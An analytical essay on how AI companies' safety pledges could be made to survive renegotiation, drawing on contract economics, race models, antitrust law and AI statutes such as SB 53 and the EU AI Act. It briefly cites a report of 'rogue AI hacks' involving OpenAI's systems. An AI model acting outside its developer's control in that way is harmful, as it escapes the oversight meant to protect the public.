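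OpenAI's response is better evidence that the reaction mattered. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Sam Altman promised the extra term on domestic surveillance and admitted at the same time that the company should not have rushed the announcement.

But these customers were not punishing a broken safety pledge. OpenAI had taken a contract that Anthropic had refused, with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes as similar. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users accused Altman of opportunism because he had earlier supported Anthropic's position. Claude was also gaining users before the dispute. It had ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and had stayed in the top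 ten since.

Earlier that week, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and by Saturday Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the US. If any customers left because of the dropped promise, far more arrived for other reasons. A public fight with the Pentagon is easier to follow than a revised safety policy, and most users had probably never read the previous version.

Employees can damage a company more than app users can because they are harder to replace. However, when the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team left, the company dissolved the team. By threatening to leave in November 2023, employees reversed a decision by directors whose duty was to OpenAI's mission. Employees may punish a company for being too cautious as well as for being careless.

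Investors have less reason to punish a company for weakening its pledge, since the change may increase profits. Anthropic still raised a very large sum when it went public nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Investors would have more reason to object if they expected a broken pledge to bring lawsuits or stricter regulation.

The press can't withdraw money or labour from a developer, but it can inform people who can. Fortune's report about OpenAI's safety team let outsiders compare the computing power the team was promised with what it reportedly received. Those people still have to act, and a single customer who gives up a better model bears all the inconvenience but barely affects the developer.

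### How hostages work

If a company would gain 20 by breaking a promise but lose only 18 in future reputation, it can make the promise believable by putting something else at risk, which economists call a "hostage". With a deposit of 3 also at stake, the company would lose 21 in total by breaking the promise, so it keeps its word.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, describes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can back up a promise of silence by confessing to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner talks. Even if the two never meet again, the prisoner will keep the promise as long as protecting the secret matters more to the prisoner than informing the police.

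The economist Oliver Williamson showed in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that a party may gain by giving a hostage. Suppose the jam factory orders a batch of unusual jars. The glassworks must spend 10 on equipment that is useless for anything else, and then 30 to make the batch. The factory does not yet know what the batch will be worth to it, but all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely.

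If the factory can cancel for free, the glassworks has to charge 50. The factory then buys half the time, and the glassworks' margin of 20 just covers the equipment on average. But the factory turns down a batch worth 40, even though it would cost only 30 to make. If the factory instead agrees to pay 10 whenever it cancels, the glassworks can charge 40 and still break even. The factory now accepts any batch worth more than 30, and its average profit rises from 12.5 to 14.5. The take-or-pay terms in the gas contracts could improve decisions in the same way.

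Giving a hostage is also risky, because the holder may provoke a breach or use a technicality to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because her captor would have less reason to keep her. But such a hostage does not compensate the holder for a real breach. The risk to the giver can be especially great if the holder could use its own specialised assets to enter the giver's business.

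A hostage can also weaken the giver in later bargaining. Raub describes an employee who buys a house near work, which reassures the employer that the employee will stay. But if another company offers a job in a distant city, the employee has less bargaining power, because accepting would mean moving house again.

### Equity, prepayments and mutual purchases

In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes commitments that support a relationship from threats that one side makes to gain an advantage. Both usually depend on irreversible, specialised investments, so a financial tie between a developer and a supplier could serve either purpose.

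Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI gives it a reason not to damage the company. If Microsoft used its leverage to take 10 from OpenAI, its shares would lose 2.7, leaving a net gain of 7.3. But if the pressure also disrupted OpenAI's business and reduced its value by 40 in total, Microsoft's shares would lose 10.8, more than the 10 it took. The stake therefore discourages destructive pressure more than it discourages demands for better terms.

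Equity does less to protect safety, because Microsoft would share in any extra profit OpenAI made by releasing a model early. Microsoft also reportedly held up OpenAI's 2025 restructuring despite its stake in the company's success.

A prepayment assures the supplier that the developer will not simply leave. But the money is worth as much to the supplier as to the developer, so the supplier has a reason to look for grounds to keep it. Minimum payments commit the developer in a similar way without requiring all the money in advance. Google, which receives such payments from Anthropic and already competes with it, is close to the kind of holder Williamson warned about. Google could not simply take the money and withhold the chips, though, because Anthropic could then end the contract.

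A supplier can put its own money at risk by extending credit. Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes in place of some rent, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic in business. The higher interest rate on notes issued during a "Breach Period" may also give Broadcom some leverage.

OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft, and Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so each stands to lose if the relationship breaks down. This may help explain why Microsoft negotiated over the Amazon deal instead of suing. But their mutual dependence did not stop either company from seeking better terms.

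These ties mainly protect the companies from each other. Nothing in the published terms suggests that a developer would forfeit its shares, credit or computing capacity by breaking a safety pledge.

### A model of pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled what could happen if broken pledges were penalised. In the model, pairs of developers race to build a valuable technology. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and go 1.5 times as fast. The winner receives a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

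If the chance of disaster is 60%, and we ignore the small profits made along the way, two safe developers earn an average of 50 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 60 and leaves its rival with nothing. Both would be better off if both were safe, yet each is tempted to cheat. In the model, this conflict arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the developers do better together by taking the risk, and above it they choose safety without outside pressure.

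In the model, developers can agree to be safe before they race, and the agreement takes effect only if both sides join. Some developers keep it, some join and then cheat, and others openly refuse to join. One type keeps the agreement and punishes cheats, but takes risks if its rival refuses to commit. The population has 100 developers, who tend to copy the most successful strategies.

When punishment applied to all risk-taking and was effective at little loss to the punisher, it also discouraged risks that were worthwhile in the model. When punishment was less efficient, many developers still behaved unsafely in the middle range, where safety would have been better for both. Voluntary agreements reduced both problems. Developers could refuse to commit and take low risks openly, while those that punished developers for breaking their commitments dominated in the lower part of the middle range.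 The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties, but smaller penalties worked less well in the middle range.

Punishing a cheat slows both developers, so it matters how much speed the honest one loses. The cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. In the mild case, the honest developer's speed falls from 1 to 0.7, so it still moves faster than the cheat. In the severe case, its speed falls to zero. Some developers that commit and then cheat can survive under these conditions.

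The model leaves out harm to outsiders, the main reason to worry about AI safety. A developer whose risk-taking ends in disaster loses its gains, but the public is not harmed, so a risk that is worthwhile in the model could be unacceptable in reality. Developers in the model can also see when a rival has cheated, whereas real developers know little about each other's unreleased AI systems.

Han and colleagues suggest that damage to its public reputation could punish a developer that cheats, but the customer figures from February 2026 do not show that this would slow the developer much. The developer's government or compute suppliers could slow it far more, but they could use the same power to demand a weaker safeguard.

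## Designs meant to survive renegotiation

A penalty for breaking a safety promise does little good if the people who could collect it agree to waive it. This can easily happen because the people the promise mostly protects are not parties to the contract.

### When both parties want to drop a safety term

Suppose a contract between a developer and its cloud supplier requires the developer to test a new model for 90 days before releasing it. The testing delays revenue for both companies but protects them from some accidents and lawsuits.

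| | Cost of the testing | Benefit of the testing | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30 | 12 | Gains 18 |
| Supplier | 10 | 3 | Gains 7 |
| Public | 0 | 200 | Loses 200 |

Together, the two companies gain 25 by deleting the requirement, and neither has to threaten the other. The supplier's right to refuse protects the public only if the supplier would lose more from the change than the developer would gain. If the supplier worried more about accidents and valued the testing at 18, it would lose 8 by giving up the testing. But the developer could pay it 13, and each would be 5 better off.

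Courts police contract changes by looking for pressure on one of the parties. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, describe a classic American case from 1902. A cannery company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents per salmon, and shipped them to Alaska. There the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. The trial court enforced the higher wage because the company had accepted it, but the appeals court did not. Courts now mostly ask whether one side made an improper threat or acted in bad faith, or whether circumstances had changed unexpectedly, but they won't get to ask if both companies like the change, because neither will bring a case.

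The companies also cannot ban all future changes to their contract. American courts do not enforce such a ban, since the parties who agreed to it can also agree to lift it.

One useful exception is that two parties can make a promise for the benefit of a named outsider and state in the contract that they cannot later withdraw it by mutual agreement. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, recognises such terms. Without one, the parties can usually still change the promise until the outsider has accepted it, relied on it or sued. A developer and its supplier could therefore give a safety institute a right to the 90 days of testing, but they would have to do so voluntarily, before either had a reason to regret it.

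### Default terms and options

Economists have designed contracts that protect an investment even though the parties remain free to renegotiate. Holden and Malani explain one with invented numbers for Apple and Corning, which makes glass for Apple's phones. Apple can spend 5 to raise the value of an order of glass from 32 to 40. Corning can spend 5 to reduce its production cost from 16 to 10. Both investments are worth making, but if the companies later split the gains equally, Apple gets only 4 from its investment and Corning only 3, so neither invests.

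In 1994, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed a contract with a default trade that one party can always insist on. Here, Corning could insist on selling five-sixths of the order for 23⅓. Investing would save Corning 5 on that trade (five-sixths of 6), just enough to cover the cost of the investment. Apple can make one final offer for the full order, so it offers 25, which leaves Corning as well off as the default would. Apple then keeps the whole 8 that its own investment adds. Both companies have reason to invest, and their total gain rises from 16 to 20.

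In 1995, Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt found a simpler solution that works when a court can tell whether the seller delivered. The contract lets the seller either deliver the goods for one price or keep them and receive a different payment. In 1996, Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein showed that even a contract for a fixed quantity can be enough. It encourages too much investment when the parties turn out to want less than that quantity and too little when they want more. If they choose the quantity well, the two errors cancel out.

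These contracts depend on conditions that may not hold between AI companies. Apple's offer has to be final, because Corning would otherwise refuse it and wait for a better one. As with Maskin's mechanism, the companies also have to agree on the facts. Holden and Malani cite theoretical work showing that even slight honest disagreement about a value or cost can produce bad outcomes. In experiments with mechanisms like Maskin's, performance fell in proportion to how much the parties' information differed.

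The designs have a more basic weakness when the investment benefits the trading partner. Suppose Corning's investment of 5 improves the glass for Apple but leaves Corning's own cost at 16. The default trade now brings Corning 10 whether or not it invests, so investing leaves it 5 worse off. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch proved more generally in 1999 that when an investment mainly benefits the partner and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, the best possible contract can be no better than having none.

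Safety work is an extreme case, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the contract. In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, option contracts increased investments that benefited a partner, although theory predicted they would not. But that partner wanted the improvement and could pay for it. A supplier may not care whether its customer's model is safer, in which case a better default price for computing capacity gives the developer no reason to test more.

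### Notice, minimum payments and several suppliers

Simpler contract terms, such as a long notice period, can protect a developer that wants to keep its safety pledge from a supplier that wants it weakened. Suppose losing the supplier's capacity costs a developer 20 a month and finding a replacement takes a year. If the supplier leaves on three months' notice, the developer loses 180. With ten months' notice, it loses only 40. Keeping the safeguard was worth 60 to the developer in the earlier illustration, including its reputation, so with ten months' notice it would refuse to weaken the safeguard even if it were certain that the supplier would leave.

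The supplier will usually want a take-or-pay commitment for a similar period in return. This protects the supplier's investment unless the whole market collapses, as it did for American gas pipelines. But it also makes pausing releases more expensive for the developer. A contract could suspend part of the minimum payment while the developer holds back a model for safety reasons. However, a developer short of customers could then falsely claim a safety pause, so someone independent would have to certify the reason.

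Having several suppliers also helps, except in a general shortage, but it costs money. Holden and Malani cite the legal scholar Steven Shavell's point that companies may line up suppliers they would not otherwise need just to avoid hold-up. None of these terms helps if the developer itself wants to weaken the pledge.

### Bonds, escrow and automatic payment

A developer can deposit money with an escrow agent, a neutral party who holds it under agreed instructions. The developer would lose the deposit if it released a model without the promised tests. A fixed deposit becomes too small if the temptation to release early keeps growing, as it may in an AI race. Tying the penalty to the model's revenue would solve this, because the penalty would rise with the earnings from an early release.

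Choosing who receives the money is harder. If the supplier receives it, the supplier has a reason to look for technical breaches. If an outsider receives it, the developer and the supplier would both gain by telling the escrow agent that nothing went wrong and sharing the deposit. The penalty in Maskin's mechanism had the same weakness.

American courts are also reluctant to enforce penalty clauses, which require a party to pay more than the other side's actual loss, although they may be more willing when both sides are experienced businesses. This is a particular problem for safety commitments because a cloud supplier may lose nothing when its customer skips a test, so a court could regard any sum large enough to deter the customer as a penalty.

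Holden and Malani imagine a machine that burns a party's cash if that party breaks its promise, or if anyone, even a court, tries to switch the machine off. Their practical version is a smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically. It would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can easily alter. Once the program was running, the parties could not cancel the payment, even if they all agreed to. Malani was an adviser to a blockchain company, and both had consulted for a blockchain startup, though they state that neither relationship affected their argument.

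Automatic payment removes the power to forgive a breach, but somebody still has to detect it. A program can check whether an auditor signed a certificate by a certain date but not whether the tests were serious, so the companies would put pressure on the auditor instead. The program also cannot excuse a reasonable breach. If a developer had to release a new model quickly because criminals were exploiting a flaw in the old one, it would still lose its deposit.

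### Outside consent and delay

The parties can instead give an outside body the right to approve any weakening of a safety term. In the 90-day testing example, the two companies together gain 25 from dropping the requirement, so a body that counted the public's loss of 200 would refuse any offer they could afford to make. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in such a position in 2025, and OpenAI's nonprofit stayed in control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto changes to the company's safety policy in this way.

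Such a body needs enough information to understand the change and enough independence to refuse it. It could also block sensible revisions, which matters when companies are still learning what to test. One compromise is to let the developer tighten its rules freely and require the body's consent only to weaken them. But it isn't always clear whether a change tightens or weakens the rules. An outside body would have had to decide, for example, whether Anthropic had good reason to remove sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand.

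A milder design requires the company to publish any weaker rule some months before it takes effect. Employees, customers and legislators could then object while the old rule still applied, and the company could not change a rule in the week it became inconvenient.

A company that plans ahead can avoid most of the effect of a mandatory delay before it changes a commitment. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026 and told investors in November that it had reached the threshold for automated research. A six-month delay on the February change would have expired in August. The delay would have had more force if the old rule had continued to cover every model the company began training before the change.

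### Safety conditions enforced by a compute supplier

A cloud supplier can enforce a condition quickly, because a developer cannot train or run a model without computing power. California came close to using suppliers this way. An April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to adopt written procedures for customers using enough capacity to train a covered model. The operator would have had to assess, among other things, whether a prospective customer intended to deploy such a model on the cluster.

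Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, the later California and New York laws impose duties only on developers.

A supplier's duty is of little use unless it comes from a law or an outside body. If it comes only from a contract, the supplier and its customer can agree to waive it, and the supplier usually earns more when the customer releases more models. A legal duty counters that incentive, since the supplier could be punished for ignoring violations.

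Suppliers could also abuse the power. Google and SpaceX both compete with Anthropic while renting it computing capacity, and Musk has said that SpaceX may take its capacity back if Anthropic's models harm humanity. A competitor that can decide a model is dangerous can delay it for commercial reasons or demand something in return for relenting. A safer arrangement would let the supplier act only after an independent body had found a breach. It would also let the supplier suspend only the model concerned, not shut down the developer's whole business.

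### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that pauses alone may lose its customers to rivals. Suppose pausing alone would cost it 100, while a pause by every leading developer would cost each of them 20 and spare each an expected loss of 50 from accidents. Each would gain 30 by pausing together. A developer can avoid the loss of 100 by making a promise that binds it only once all the others have joined. But a single holdout can then keep the agreement from taking effect, and each member must be able to tell whether the others are really pausing.

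*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for developers to cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, and agreed pauses. Under one scheme, a developer whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop that kind of work until they had dealt with the risk.

In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause might be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement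 to restrict output, one of the main things the act was meant to prevent.

The law is much less of an obstacle to a company acting alone. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision, but assisting the other project presumably requires its consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's current promises to delay probably carry less legal risk, because they depend on what its rivals do but not on their consent.

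Existing exceptions to antitrust law do not clearly cover a joint pause. A federal law on joint research protects qualifying projects from being ruled illegal automatically and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead proposes letting developers agree to pauses that are temporary, open to review and linked to a specific danger. Without clearer rules, companies may avoid even lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly for this reason.

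AI companies have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow development. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They argued that an agreement to develop AI more slowly reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

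Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to each company slowing down on its own. An essay and some supportive replies are weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows that companies can be sued before they have agreed on any details.

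Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which makes help from his administration less likely.

### The Windfall Clause

Another kind of joint promise lets each company develop AI as fast as it likes but reduces what it gains by winning the race. Under a Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes.

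Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study its effect on a race in which safety precautions slow a developer down. The leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If every developer knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety *s*, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster, is

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, on a scale from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

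With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. If the companies value the donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the winnings halves *e* to 0.4 and raises the chance to 50%. Pledging three-quarters reduces *e* to 0.2, which lets the leader be completely safe. If the companies value the donations less, they have to pledge more to get the same result.

Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They find that companies often do better by signing, especially when the race is dangerous, and seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The clause also has an advantage over a fixed deposit, because the pledge grows with the profits that create the temptation.

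The pledge may be hard to enforce once payment is due, because a company with enormous profits from AI could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it for refusing to pay. The company could also remove the pledge earlier, while it needed investors more than goodwill. OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' profits, a related idea, because it needed SoftBank's money.

### What the laws on safety frameworks enforce

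A law can give the public an enforcer that neither company chose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill after opposition, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer measures and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models and responds to serious incidents. Developers must also report on new models at release, and may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

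SB 53 therefore turns a pledge into a legal duty, but it sets no minimum level of safety, so the company still decides how demanding that duty is. A company that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and the justification does not have to show that the risk has fallen. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply by publishing the change and explaining why it made it.

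The 30 days also start when the company changes its framework, so it could release a model under weaker rules before publishing them. At release, it would have to publish a report on that model summarizing the risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. The report may alert careful readers, but a notice period before the change would protect the public better.

SB 53 is more useful when a company quietly neglects a commitment. If OpenAI had included its promise of computing power for its superalignment team in such a framework, failing to deliver it could have been unlawful. Only the attorney general can sue, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three main cloud suppliers total about $1 million every 15 minutes. Unless a court counted many separate violations,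 publicity would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

SB 53 also did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's systems, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called SB 53's narrower scope a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it also lets companies write most of the promises that the state enforces. The penalties are somewhat higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

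CSIS describes how requirements for outside evaluation disappeared from both laws before they were final. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, S.B. 315. An outside evaluator can check whether a company has followed its framework but cannot prevent the company from rewriting it.

Legislatures have reasons to begin with flexible laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also treats SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later policies. A legislature that fixed detailed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen some bad ones, as Anthropic did. But under a flexible law, the company keeps the power to lower the standard.

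The European Union leaves companies less of that power. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that revises its framework or leaves the code still has to meet those duties by other means.

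The European Commission can object if it finds a company's measures inadequate, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The duties are broad, so a company and the Commission could still disagree about whether a safeguard is necessary.

### The federal bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies.

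*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would require | Main weakness as a protection |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
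| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Relies on independent organisations instead of direct government testing |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government standards, evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing a promise to pause. It would let the regulator require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. A company could not remove such a limit by revising its own policy. The liability rule would also give some injured outsiders their own claim, which the developer and its supplier could not sign away.

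The government could still waive the rules itself, or use them to obtain something else. The Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June, would run the new system, and a regulator that can block a release is in a strong position to ask for unrelated concessions. A right of appeal would limit this power only if a court could hear the case before lost sales made the company give in.

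Developers also bargain over the laws that would bind them. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Once passed, however, a statute is harder to renegotiate than a contract, because a company has to persuade a legislature in public.

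### Four tests

A safety term is more likely to stay in force if it has a **verifiable trigger**, so that a court or another outsider can tell when the company has broken it. The term also needs **outside enforcement** by someone who can act without waiting for the developer or its partner to complain. The **penalty should grow with the gain from breaking the term**, or it will eventually be too small to deter a company with a more valuable model. Finally, the term must be **hard for the parties to waive**, even when both would gain from dropping it.

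The scores below are judgements about typical versions of each design. A contract or law with different details could do better or worse.

| Design | Verifiable trigger | Outside enforcement | Growing penalty | Resists waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default terms and options | Yes, if a court can verify delivery | No | No | No |
| Take-or-pay, long notice and several suppliers | Yes for payments and dates | No | No | No |
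| Deposit in escrow | Depends on the promise | Only if an outsider can claim the money | Yes, if tied to revenue | Only if an outsider must consent |
| Automatic payment | Only for facts a program can check | Yes | Yes, if tied to revenue | Yes |
| Outside body's consent | Yes for changes to the text | Yes, if the body can sue | Not needed if the change is void | Yes |
| Delay and publicity before a change | Yes | Partly, through public pressure | Partly | Only until the delay ends |
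| Conditions enforced by a compute supplier | Depends on the condition | Only if the law obliges the supplier to act | Yes, since losing capacity costs more as models earn more | Only if the law forbids waiver |
| Joint promise with rivals | Weak, since unreleased models are secret | No | Partly, if rivals stop pausing too | Partly, since every member must agree |
| Windfall Clause | Yes for profits | Only if recipients can sue | Yes | Only if recipients must consent |
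| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Partly, since companies write the terms | Yes | No | No, since the company can rewrite its framework |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Partly, since the duties are broad | Yes | Partly, since the maximum fine grows with sales | Yes for the duties in the act |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Partly, depending on the standards | Yes | Partly, through liability | Yes against companies, but not against the government |
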